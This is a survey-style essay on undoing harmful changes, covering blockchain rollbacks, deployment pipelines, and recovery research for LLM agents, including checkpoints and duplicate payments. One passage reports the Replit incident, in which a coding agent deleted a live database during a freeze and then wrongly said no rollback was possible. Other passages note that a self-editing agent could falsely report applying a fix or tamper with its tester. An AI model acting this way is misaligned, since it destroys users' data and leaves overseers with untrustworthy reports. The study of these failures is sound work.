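On 26 December 2025 an attacker copied tokens on the Flow blockchain, whose software should only have let people move them. According to Flow (2026), the attacker made about 88 billion counterfeit FLOW, the network's own currency, and large amounts of twelve other tokens. The network's validators, the operators who agree on each new block, halted it within six hours. Almost all the counterfeit FLOW was still in the attacker's accounts, but the attacker had already moved about $3.9 million to other blockchains.

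The Flow Foundation, which supports the network, considered a full rollback to a checkpoint from before the attack. It dropped the idea after consulting exchanges and the operators of bridges, services that move tokens between blockchains. These businesses keep their own records, which a rollback of Flow would not have changed. For example, a customer might have deposited genuine FLOW at an exchange during those six hours and sold it for dollars. A rollback would have returned the FLOW to the customer, who would also have kept the dollars, and the exchange would have taken the loss.

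The network kept its whole history and repaired the damage with new transactions. It froze 1,060 accounts, under 0.01% of the total. Most of the frozen accounts had received counterfeit tokens through ordinary trades. Validators then installed temporary software that let a governance council remove the counterfeits from those accounts and destroy them. Exchanges had received about 1.09 billion counterfeit FLOW, and by 6 January they had returned 484 million of it for destruction.

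The recovery was slow and hurt some bystanders. Nobody could make a transaction for two days, and the part of the network that runs Ethereum-style programs stayed closed for six. Innocent owners of frozen accounts had to wait for investigators to clear them, though many were cleared less than a day after the network reopened. The Foundation put some of its own money into the trading pools that the attacker had drained. Flow also gave a council the power to take tokens out of people's accounts, and promised to revoke that power once the recovery was complete.

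Cronos, a blockchain linked to the exchange Crypto.com, made the opposite choice in August 2026, after an attacker pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed $120.4 million against it. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that the validators agreed to discard 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour and 54 minutes of history, including every transaction unrelated to the attack. The rollback reversed about $111.2 million, but not the $9.19 million that had already left the network.

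Cronos was producing blocks again about 11 hours after the attack began, far sooner than Flow. But exchanges and bridges then had to reconcile their own records with the new history, work that Flow had tried to spare them. Cronos could rewind its chain because it has few decision-makers. Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind* reports that it has 33 validators, all invited.

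The two attacks differed too much to compare their results fairly. Still, a rollback harms bystanders more the further back it goes, so it was easier to justify on Cronos, where it covered less than two hours, than on Flow, where it would have covered about six.

### Undoing first and recording afterwards

Even a single log can be wrong about the system it describes. Suppose a company tests a new version of a program on live traffic, and the monitoring software crashes partway through. The release software records that the deployment failed but leaves the new version running. Anyone who reads the log will believe that the old version is still serving customers.

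Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, propose a remedy, which they built into software that updates the abilities of a robot arm. A new version is provisional while it is running but the log has no final entry for it. Each update goes as follows:

1. Before changing anything, the software stores an undo routine that contains the old version's details, and sets a deadline.
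2. It switches to the new version, which is now provisional.
3. If the trial succeeds, it records that the new version is permanent.
4. If anything goes wrong, or the deadline passes, it runs the undo routine.
5. After the undo, it records the outcome: "rolled back" if the routine finished, or "failed" if the routine itself crashed.

The record is written last because, before the undo, it would only be a prediction. Qin and colleagues still call the method audit-first because the log determines which version should be running, and the software changes the live system to match.

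They tested it by causing errors at twelve points in the process, 50 times each. They also ran the same 600 trials on a variant that skips the undo, records a failure and leaves the partial deployment running. The table shows how often they judged that the log matched the live system.

| Where the error occurred | Undo first, then record | Leave the new version running |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the trial | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
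| The undo routine itself | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Writing the record | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Total | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 |

The log can agree with the outcome even when recovery fails. The method restored the old version in 400 of the 600 trials. In the other 200, the undo routine crashed and the new version was still running at the end, and the log correctly recorded "failed" and the reason.

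The variant's score is weak evidence of how often ordinary systems go wrong because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, its failures follow from its design. The variant ended all 600 trials with a record of failure and the new version live, which they count as agreement only where their own method would also have ended there. The useful result is that their own software never got stuck in a provisional state. It was also fast, finishing 95% of its trials within about a third of a second, although the trial period had been shortened to 0.3 seconds for the test.

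The method doesn't cover a crash of the host, the machine or process that runs the release software. If the operating system kills the process after the undo but before recording it, the log may still show a trial in progress, and the undo is lost because the software kept its list of active versions in memory. A person then has to inspect the system and reconcile it with the log. Qin and colleagues suggest writing the list to disk before each change and replaying it on restart, which is close to how ARIES lets a database resume a half-finished undo.

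In one proposed design for a fleet of machines, which its designers have not built, each machine tries the update and reports to a coordinator. The coordinator tells all of them to keep the update only if every machine reports success, and a missing report counts as a failure. There still seems to be a problem if the coordinator is down for longer than the deadline. A machine that has passed its trial can either wait, which breaks the deadline, or revert, which may leave it on a different version from the others when the coordinator returns and tells them all to keep the update.

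### Copies of a self-modifying agent

None of these cases involved copies of an AI system that had changed itself, so applying them to such a system is an inference. Suppose the support company runs 40 copies of its agent that all read their rules from one shared log, and one copy proposes the refund rule.

The rule is easiest to undo before the other copies have it. The company could save the old prompt, set a deadline, and let two copies try the rule for a day. If the refunds look wrong, the harness puts the old prompt back and then records what happened. This undoes less than deleting an uncommitted entry in Raft does, because the two copies will already have talked to customers, and restoring the prompt doesn't reverse any refunds they paid.

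After all 40 copies have adopted the rule, the company should append a withdrawal and leave the original entry in place. A copy that is offline at the time will find the withdrawal when it catches up with the log. If the company deleted the entry instead, that copy would find nothing new and might keep paying refunds. The company could delete the entry, since it controls all its copies much as a small group controls Cronos. But an outside service that has already acted on the rule won't change its records to reflect the deletion.

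The withdrawal may not last if a copy can propose the rule again. The rule could survive in a copy's own notes, just as the overflow transaction survived on Bitcoin nodes that hadn't upgraded. Bitcoin's patch rejected every transaction that was too large, not only the one in block 74,638. The company would similarly need a check in the harness that rejects any rule allowing refunds without a receipt, however a copy words it, which is harder than checking whether a number is too large.

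Many agents would not share a log. If each copy modifies itself separately, the 40 logs start the same and then diverge, like those of Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. The company can append a withdrawal of the rule to each log, but some copies may have reworded the rule or built other rules on it, so someone has to check each log. Restoring every copy to the point where the logs diverged would be simpler but, as usual, would lose everything learned since.

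Raft also assumes that a faulty server stops and never sends false messages. A copy that can edit its own harness could violate this assumption, since a bad edit could make it report that it had applied the withdrawal when it hadn't. So the company would need to check from outside which prompt, tools and weights each copy is running.

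## Whether a system can write its own undo procedure

A model may have to write the undo procedure for a change that no programmer anticipated. In Wang and Qi's test, a model wrote undo procedures after the old prompt was gone, and they did worse than restoring the saved copy. An agent could do better by writing the undo procedure together with the change, while it can still read the old state.

Sah and colleagues built EvoUndo around this idea. A model that wants to change its harness has to submit four things:

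1. the change itself,
2. a witness program, which runs before the change and saves what the undo will need,
3. a recovery program, which undoes the change,
4. a declared scope, which lists the parts of the harness that the change affects.

EvoUndo checks the scope that the model declares for a change by running the change and comparing the harness before and after. It rejects the submission if the change affected anything outside that scope. In tests, it caught all 300 deliberately incomplete scopes and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones.

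### Testing an undo in other states

In the example of the timeout raised from 30 seconds to 60, a careless model could skip the witness and write a recovery program that always sets the timeout to 30. This would work for the harness the model was editing, but it would be wrong for one whose timeout was originally 300 or one that had no timeout setting.

EvoUndo therefore tests each undo in many different states. For a starting state $s$, it computes

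$$\hat{s} = u(m(s),\, w(s),\, r),$$

where $m$ is the change, $w$ the witness program and $u$ the recovery program. The receipt $r$ identifies anything that the change created, such as a network connection, because a witness program can't save a connection that doesn't exist yet. The undo works in that state if $\hat{s}$ matches $s$, ignoring details such as timestamps.

In the main experiment, an undo had to work in all 10 states that EvoUndo used for feedback to the model. It then had to work in at least 19 of 20 hidden states of the same general kind, and in at least 19 of 20 that differed in structure, such as by containing unfamiliar settings. The model writes the undo and a separate program tests it. This setup is useful only if the model can't edit the tester.

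### Missing information and missing commands

Sah and colleagues gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, one attempt at each of 600 tasks that required a change to a simulated harness.

| Result of the first attempt | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The change worked and its undo passed | 281 |
| The change didn't achieve its purpose | 122 |
| The change worked but its undo failed | 197 |

About 41% of the useful changes came with an undo that failed the test, and the results varied greatly with the kind of change. Of 100 changes to settings, 96 passed and none failed because of the undo. Of 100 changes to middleware (a chain of steps that every request passes through), one passed, and 75 worked but had a faulty undo.

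The researchers then gave the model up to four more attempts at each of the 197 faulty undos, with feedback on what had gone wrong. None of the four styles of feedback they tried fixed any of the undos, while fresh attempts without feedback fixed 6. The failure of the feedback was surprising because the best realistic style had fixed 114 of 120 undos that the researchers had broken on purpose.

To find out whether working undos existed at all, the researchers wrote a program, called an oracle, that builds undos by fixed rules without a language model. For each step of a change, the oracle saves the old value and adds a step that restores it, then runs the restoring steps in reverse order. It could use only the commands that the model had for writing undos, which the researchers call the recovery language. The original recovery language could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing, and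 with it the oracle fixed 48 of the 197 cases. A richer language could also restore files, network connections, event listeners (code that runs when a particular event occurs) and the order of the middleware chain, and with it the oracle fixed 191. The remaining six failed because of flaws in the oracle's own rules, so they may be fixable too.

The model may have failed on the 48 because it lacked information, but on the other 143 it also lacked the commands it needed. Sah and colleagues tested this by varying the feedback and the language separately. Brief feedback named the part of the harness that hadn't recovered and the type of error. Detailed feedback added the exact location, the order in which the change had run, and what still differed. The table shows how many undos the model fixed within four attempts.

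| Feedback | Recovery language | Fixable in the original language (48) | Fixable only in the richer one (143) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Original | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Original | 38 | 0 |
| Brief | Richer | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed | Richer | 34 | 133 |

Suppose a change inserts a rate limiter at the front of the middleware chain, and no command can restore the chain's original order. Telling the model exactly what is wrong won't help it undo the change. An operator who lets an agent make a new kind of change should therefore also give it the commands to reverse it.

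The 48 cases are harder to interpret. Detailed feedback fixed 38 of them, which suggests the model had lacked information, but the richer language with only brief feedback also fixed 38. Once the model had the richer language, detailed feedback made it slightly worse. A smaller replication with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, confirmed that detailed feedback and the richer language both help, but not that they interfere with each other.

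With the richer language and brief feedback, 461 of the 478 useful changes eventually had an undo that passed. An operator who refused every change without a tested undo would then lose about 4% of the useful changes, compared with 41% if the operator kept only the model's first attempts at an undo.

That estimate is probably optimistic because the model saw summary results from the hidden states during these repairs. The researchers therefore ran another study on 300 new tasks, in which the hidden states gave no feedback. With 2 feedback states, 16.8% of the passes were false. Using 20 feedback states eliminated the false passes, but the share of tasks that ended with an accepted undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. A strict test also rejects undos that would nearly always work.

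The harness was a simulation without outside services. Sah and colleagues also kept each change fixed while the model worked on the undo procedure, so the model couldn't pass by weakening the change until it did nothing. But this also ruled out making the same improvement in a way that is easier to undo, which an engineer might prefer. For example, a change could store the new timeout under a new name and leave the old setting in place.

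### Saving the old values instead

A model may not need to write the undo procedure, because the harness can save the old values before a change overwrites them and restore them later. Sah and colleagues compared this method with EvoUndo on 300 tasks. In each task, a second, legitimate change followed the first, and the undo had to remove the first and keep the second.

The support agent's refund rule and date repair fit this pattern. The rule changed the prompt and the repair changed a tool, so restoring only the old prompt removes the rule and keeps the repair. Undoing one change is harder when both affect the same part. If the agent had added a delivery rule to the prompt after the refund rule, restoring the prompt from before the refund rule would remove both.

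| Method | Later change to a different part | Later change to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the overwritten values | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the undo the model wrote | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The model's undo procedure never succeeded where restoring the overwritten values had failed. The saved values also took up less than half as much space and needed no model calls.

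An operator should have the harness save old prompts, settings and code automatically. A model-written undo is worth trying for state that nobody can copy and restore, such as an open network connection or a booking at another company. EvoUndo is meant for such state, but Sah and colleagues haven't shown that it does better there.

A later test by the same team shows how little an agent can do when it can't check whether a service carried out its request. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated services such as payment and messaging that carry out a request but whose confirmation gets lost. An agent that retries may charge a customer twice. A stripped-down version of EvoUndo, with a local record but no way to inspect the service and no ready-made reverse actions, recovered in 43.9% of the cases that the agent could otherwise handle, compared with 42.8% for simply retrying. The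 researchers caution that this version doesn't represent the full EvoUndo.

Changing the services helped much more. Agents running on two commercial models recovered in 97% of cases when all twelve services could detect and ignore repeated requests, compared with 33% when only some could.

### Writing the cancellations into the plan

When an agent books travel, each action usually has an obvious compensation, such as cancelling the booking. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts Garcia-Molina's saga pattern to such agents. In its example, a model plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back. Once the user approves the plan, SagaLLM turns it into a sequence of bookings, each paired with its cancellation. If the Cologne hotel is full, SagaLLM cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order, and returns to planning.

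SagaLLM keeps its record of completed actions outside the model, because models lose track of what has already happened. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, DeepSeek R1 had to revise a plan for wedding guests after a 1 p.m. traffic alert. Its new plan had a driver leaving for the airport at about 1 p.m., although the driver had arrived there at 12:40. An agent with such an inaccurate record might cancel the wrong bookings. SagaLLM also uses separate agents, each with a short context, to check the plan, because models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

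There is little evidence that SagaLLM works as a way of undoing things. Its experiments, from March 2025, are example schedules for four planning problems. They show what models got wrong without SagaLLM but include no success rates for it.

### Reading the cancellations from a log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, criticise SagaLLM on three grounds:

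- Unexpected failures send it back to planning, which can become an expensive loop.
- It relies on a model to write the code for the plan, to find the compensation for each action, and to work out the inputs for that compensation, and the model can make any of these up.
- It can't recover agents that run fixed code, because it generates its own workflow from a prompt.

RAC works as an add-on to existing agents and writes every tool call to a log. When a call fails, it goes through these steps:

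1. It retries the call if the fault looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for an alternative.
3. If that fails too, it reads the log backwards and compensates every completed action.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone.

The log therefore determines what RAC undoes and in what order. To find the compensation for an action, RAC looks first in the developer's settings and then in the tool's own description, which might list "cancel flight" as the reverse of "book flight". If neither specifies one, it asks a model. RAC asked a model in most of the experiments, so part of the second criticism also applies to it, though it needs the model for less.

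Perera and colleagues added three problems with failures that the task description doesn't mention. In the hardest, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded, including for an ordinary agent whose prompt explained how to recover.

| Problem | Model | Prompted agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
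|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third booking always fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did best with the weaker model. With GPT-5.4, the prompted agent matched it on all three problems, and no system solved the group booking. The comparison with SagaLLM also needs caution, because its published code failed to run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. Three runs are very few, and two of the paper's tables give different results for RAC with the same model on one of the easier problems.

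Their concern about replanning has some support. When they removed the limits on SagaLLM for the problem with permanent breakdowns, it ran ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, using 5 million tokens before it gave up.

### Refusing actions without an undo

If RAC can't find a compensation for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues argue that printing a line of text needs no "unprint", and that stopping whenever a compensation is missing would make ordinary agents unusable. But under the same rule, RAC could report a complete rollback after the agent had emailed a customer.

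*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. The system blocks any action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, a request to delete a file moves the file to a backup instead.

Before each repair attempt, STRATUS calculates a severity score for the service from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. During the repair, it saves each action on a stack, together with the state that the action changed. If the service has crashed or is worse off at the end, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack, latest first. Although it is called an agent, it follows fixed steps. In one example, a faulty software image raises the severity score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

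Chen and colleagues tested the value of the undo on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, each failed one undone first | 9 of 13 |

Retrying barely helped unless STRATUS first undid the effects of the failed attempt, presumably because each failure left the service harder to repair. The large difference, though from a small test, suggests that an undo procedure can make an agent more capable as well as safer.

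The guarantee depends on the undo restoring the earlier state exactly and on only one agent making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo isn't always possible, for example when an application has acted on something outside the cloud service.

Software can sometimes save the witness for an outside service without help from a model. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places a program between the agent and a remote database. When the agent changes rows, this program saves their original values in the same transaction, so the database can't make the change without also saving what an undo needs. A rollback restores the agent's local files and uses the saved values to reverse the remote changes. This still depends on the service accepting the reversal, and compensation can itself fail (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

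### When the agent is wrong about its undo

An agent can also fail to identify a working undo that is available to it. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. During a freeze in which the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent ruled out a rollback and said that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post by Lemkin that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Both statements were wrong. Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

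The mistake could easily have become permanent if a user had believed the agent and either started rebuilding the database by hand or deleted what was left of the project. Lemkin told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's answer, given how often AI systems "lie".

Language models produce plausible answers about their own abilities whether or not they have checked them, so an agent's claim that it can or can't undo something is weak evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was improving its rollback system, separating test databases from live ones, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Users would also benefit from a list of restore points that comes straight from the storage system, so they don't have to ask the agent what it can restore.

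## What a restore does not bring back

A restore can work as designed and still leave a system in trouble. It may return the project files to their ten o'clock state while leaving the agent's notes as they were at noon, and it does not reverse a payment the agent made at eleven. Distributed systems engineers studied both problems long before language-model agents existed, and much of their theory applies to agents.

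### States that never existed together

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares recording the state of a distributed system to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too large for one photograph, so several photographers each capture part of it and piece the pictures together. They can't all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep flying, so one bird may appear twice and another not at all.

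In their smallest example, two programs, P and Q, pass a single token back and forth, so the token is always with P, with Q or in transit. Suppose someone records P while it has the token, then records Q and the connection after P has sent the token but before Q receives it. The combined record contains two tokens, one at P and one in transit. If the person instead records the connection before P sends the token, and P and Q while it is in transit, the record contains none. Each part of these records was accurate when recorded, but the system was never in either combined state.

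*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the condition that rules out such records. A system's state is consistent if, whenever one program's state includes having received a message, the sender's state includes having sent it. A message can be recorded as sent but not received, because it may still be on its way. The restored state only has to be one that could have arisen without a failure and that fits everything the system has already shown the outside world, even if the system was never in that state.

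Chandy and Lamport found a way to record a consistent state while the system keeps running. When a program records its state, it sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections before it sends anything else. A program that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state does so before reading another message. This ensures that no program's record includes receiving a message that the sender's record doesn't include sending. If a message arrives after a program has recorded its state but before the marker on that connection, the program saves it as a message in transit. The method assumes that no message is lost and that messages on each connection arrive in the order they were sent.

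For a single agent on one machine, it is easier to pause everything briefly and save it all. The marker method is more relevant to a company whose agents run on different machines and write to one another.

### The domino effect

When programs save their states independently, restoring one can require restoring the others too. Suppose the support company also runs a warehouse agent. The two agents exchange messages, and each saves its state on its own schedule.

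| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Both agents save |
| 9:30 | Support agent writes to warehouse agent |
| 10:00 | Warehouse agent saves |
| 10:30 | Warehouse agent writes to support agent |
| 11:00 | Support agent saves |
| 11:30 | Support agent writes to warehouse agent |
| 12:00 | Warehouse agent saves |
| 12:30 | Warehouse agent writes to support agent |
| 13:00 | Support agent saves |
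| 13:30 | Support agent writes to warehouse agent |
| 14:00 | Support agent fails |

The support agent goes back to 13:00, which should lose an hour of work. But the warehouse agent has received a 13:30 message that the restored support agent has not sent, so it has to return to 12:00. This undoes its own 12:30 message, which the support agent's 13:00 checkpoint includes, so the support agent has to return to 11:00. That undoes the 11:30 message, and the warehouse agent goes back to 10:00. The same thing happens twice more, until both agents are at 9:00 and have lost the whole day's work despite four later checkpoints.

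This is the domino effect. The usual remedy is for all the programs to save together, so that each can always restart from its latest checkpoint. This also reduces storage. Elnozahy and colleagues note that $N$ programs that save independently may need to keep up to $N(N+1)/2$ checkpoints, which is 820 for 40 copies of an agent, while programs that save together need only one each. But saving together causes delays, because the whole group has to save before any program can safely send something to the outside world.

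Unlike an ordinary calculation, an agent can be told to disregard an input. The company could leave the warehouse agent in its 14:00 state and tell it to disregard the 13:30 message. This compensating change avoids losing the day's work, and it works if the agent has only read the message. If the agent has since rewritten its notes or repacked an order because of the message, someone also has to find and correct those changes.

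### A scan that outlives the files it checked

The same problem can arise inside a single agent, because its conversation, files and running programs are separate, and a checkpoint may cover only some of them. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve agent systems, five of them in detail, and found three common recovery boundaries.

| What the checkpoint covers | Systems | What a restore leaves as it is |
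|---|---|---|
| The framework's own state, such as messages, intermediate results and pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI | Project files, running programs |
| The workspace, meaning the project's files | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, files elsewhere, often much of the conversation |
| The whole sandbox, including its files and memory | E2B | Anything stored outside the sandbox |

A coding agent might remove malware from a repository before release, scan the cleaned files and note that they passed. If something then goes wrong, a restore could bring back the infected files but leave the agent's notes unchanged. The notes would still record a pass, so the agent may release the infected repository as verified. This can happen even when the scan result is genuine and the checkpoint is undamaged, because the result applies to the cleaned files, which the restore replaced.

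Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity. The facts that an agent relies on for security, such as a passed check or a user's approval, have to fit together after a restore as parts of one valid, uninterrupted history. In slightly simplified notation, they describe the system after a restore as

$$\hat{X} = (s_K,\ \rho,\ W_t),$$

where $s_K$ is the saved state of the parts inside the recovery boundary $K$, $\rho$ is whatever state the other parts happen to be in, and $W_t$ is the outside world at the time $t$ of the restore. A part outside the boundary may be newer than the checkpoint because it kept running, or older because a crash sent it back to its starting state. So $\hat{X}$ can combine three different moments.

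They list five conditions under which this breaks execution continuity:

- **Missing parts.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent checks a deployment file and notes that it is valid. After a crash, the framework restores the note, but the file comes back from its original template, and the agent deploys a version that nobody checked.
- **Mismatched parts.** The restored parts come from different moments. The conversation may date from after a successful test and the code from before the patch that the agent tested.
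- **A changed outside world.** An agent saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves, a restore brings back the old list, and the next document goes to a former employee.
- **A rerun with a different result.** Before a release, an agent runs a random sample of tests and one of them finds a defect, but the agent crashes before recording it. After the restore, a new sample misses the defect and the release goes ahead.
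- **Forgotten actions.** An agent asks a service for a new password-like credential and crashes before writing it down. After the restore, it asks again and uses the new one, while the old one stays active with nobody keeping track of it.

The malware case is an example of missing parts. Widening the boundary to include the agent's notes would prevent it, but the agent would not have learned that an employee had left, however widely an operator drew the boundary around it.

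### Restores in 1,735 runs

Wu and colleagues measured how often these conditions occur by running 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks, mostly command-line work, on all five systems with the same model, DeepSeek-v4. In each run they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own restore function and looked for the five failures. The table gives the number of runs, out of 347 per system, in which each failure appeared.

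| System | Missing parts | Mismatched parts | Changed outside world | Different result on rerun | Forgotten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| Share of all runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B, which saves the whole sandbox at once, had no missing or mismatched parts. Restoring the system's own state this way therefore works well for operators who can take full snapshots. But in about half of E2B's runs the agent did something different when it ran again from the same snapshot, and in 55 runs the outside world had changed.

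Restoring in Hermes or Cline can leave the files and the conversation at different points. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores the chosen files but removes only the last turn of the conversation, however old the checkpoint is, so a user who goes back five turns gets files that are four turns behind the conversation.

Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task as relevant to security. This is a broad test, so these numbers are not accident rates. The 67.7% for reruns also partly reflects how unpredictable language models are. The systems save at different times, so the table can't be used to rank them. For example, CrewAI had no failures from a changed outside world because its checkpoint came at the start of a task, before the agent had looked at anything outside. However, when the researchers deliberately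 tried to exploit 30 of the confirmed failures by giving the agent misleading instructions, they succeeded every time.

The low figure for forgotten actions is the least reassuring one for the support company. Few benchmark tasks require the agent to send a message or move money, so it had little to forget. An agent that constantly issues refunds would presumably do much worse.

The agents' choice of words also contributed. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the runs, such as "now", "current state" and "previous run", whose meaning depends on when someone reads them. An agent that noted "the current version passed" before a restore may apply the note to a different version afterwards. Writing the version number instead takes no extra effort, and it would have made the malware case easy to catch, since a note that named the scanned version wouldn't match the restored files. Wu and colleagues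 also suggest saving the next step and the conditions for success along with the state, because a vague plan gives the model more ways to continue differently.

### Outputs that nobody can recall

A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't take back the notes it has handed out. Elnozahy and colleagues use these examples to introduce the output commit problem. Before a system sends any output to the outside world, it has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. A bank would save the record of a withdrawal before the machine releases the cash. The system should also save each input before acting on it, because the customer may not be willing or able to type everything again.

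An operator can meet this requirement by saving a checkpoint before every output, which is slow if outputs are frequent. The alternative is to log every unpredictable event, so that after a crash the system can replay its execution up to the last output. A language model's replies are unpredictable, so the log has to include them, as ActiveGraph's does.

This theory deals with crashes, after which everyone wants the latest possible state, including the withdrawal. An operator undoing a harmful change wants a state from before the change, and so from before any payments that resulted from it. Saving the state before each refund wouldn't help the support company, because it would still choose a state older than all of those checkpoints.

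A payment can be lost or repeated when an agent recovers from a crash. The agent can pay and then record the payment, or record it and then pay, and the crash may come between the two steps. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows of payments, messages and changes to resources, and caused a failure at that point in each. When the agent acted before recording, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded before acting, recovery went wrong in 93, because the restored record showed an action that had never taken place. The test put every crash at the worst possible moment, so it doesn't measure how often these errors happen, but it shows that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

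*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that can avoid both errors by recording its intention to act, then acting, then recording the outcome. If a crash leaves an intention without an outcome, the runtime marks the action as unknown. It may request a receipt if the service offers them, but it never simply repeats the action. This prevents double payments but leaves some cases for a person to investigate. It doesn't reverse anything that has already happened, and Zhang doesn't claim that it does.

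### A retry that looks like a new request

Many services protect customers against accidental repeats. Each request has a unique reference, and the service doesn't carry out a second request with the same reference. An ordinary program retries with the same reference because it sends the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may give it a new reference.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to transfer $500. The agent generates a reference and the transfer goes through. A later step fails, the agent crashes, and its framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then transfers $500 again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a separate request and carries it out, so the recipient ends up with $1,000. Using the model's most predictable setting doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding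 differences in the hardware can still change the text it generates.

In one test, the coding agent Claude Code, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, made payments through a simulated bank that checked references for duplicates. All 10 runs in which the agent went back to a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint did. Ten runs with one model and one simulated bank can't show how often this happens in real systems, but the contrast leaves little doubt that the restore caused the duplicates.

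Zheng and colleagues also searched the public records of twelve agent frameworks and found reports of similar trouble in all of them, including emails sent twice and customers charged repeatedly. None of the twelve guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding a session can't undo effects outside it. (A restore can also revive a single-use permission that the agent has already spent.)

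Their proposed defence, ACRFence, is a program between the agent and outside services. It works as follows:

1. It logs every call that nobody can reverse, along with the service's response.
2. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that vary between runs, such as references and timestamps, and looks at those that express the intention, such as the recipient and the amount.
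3. If the intention is the same, ACRFence returns the logged response to the agent and sends nothing to the service. This is the replay case.
4. If the intention is different, it blocks the call, shows the earlier entry, and lets the call through only if someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. This is the fork case.

The rule is sensible because a changed request after a restore isn't always a mistake. Someone may have gone back specifically to pay a different person. But Zheng and colleagues did not build or test ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deceived by one. ACRFence might also treat a legitimate second payment as a repeat, for example when a customer returns two items at $40 each and the refunds have the same recipient and amount.

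A simpler way to prevent the duplicate payment would be for the harness to create the reference from something that doesn't change, such as the invoice number. The bank could then recognise the retry however the model words it. For each kind of action, a developer would have to decide what makes two requests the same, a decision that ACRFence leaves to a language model.

Research on undoing any of this is recent. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent state and found 269 that deal with retrieving stored information, 200 that deal with writing it and 27 that expose a rollback mechanism. These 27 include work on reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect outside the system, though the last kind is rarer still. The share with rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, but none of the classified works reported how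 often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates. Research papers may also lag behind products, since all five systems that Wu and colleagues tested have a restore function.

### Seven meanings of "replay"

An event log might seem to avoid these problems because it never forgets a payment. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, checks how far that is true of ActiveGraph, the log-based system that Nakajima had presented in an earlier paper. People who say that a log can be replayed may mean any of seven things:

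| Kind of replay | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file is identical to the original |
| Trace | The log has the same events in the same order |
| Projection | Applying the events gives the same state |
| Path | The agent makes the same sequence of model calls and actions |
| Decision | The agent reaches the same conclusion |
| Execution | The code can run again on recorded results, with no new calls to models or services |
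| Environment | The outside world is as the log describes it |

One kind of reproducibility doesn't guarantee another. An agent may reach the same decision by a different path, and a byte-for-byte copy of a log may lack a reply that the code needs in order to run again.

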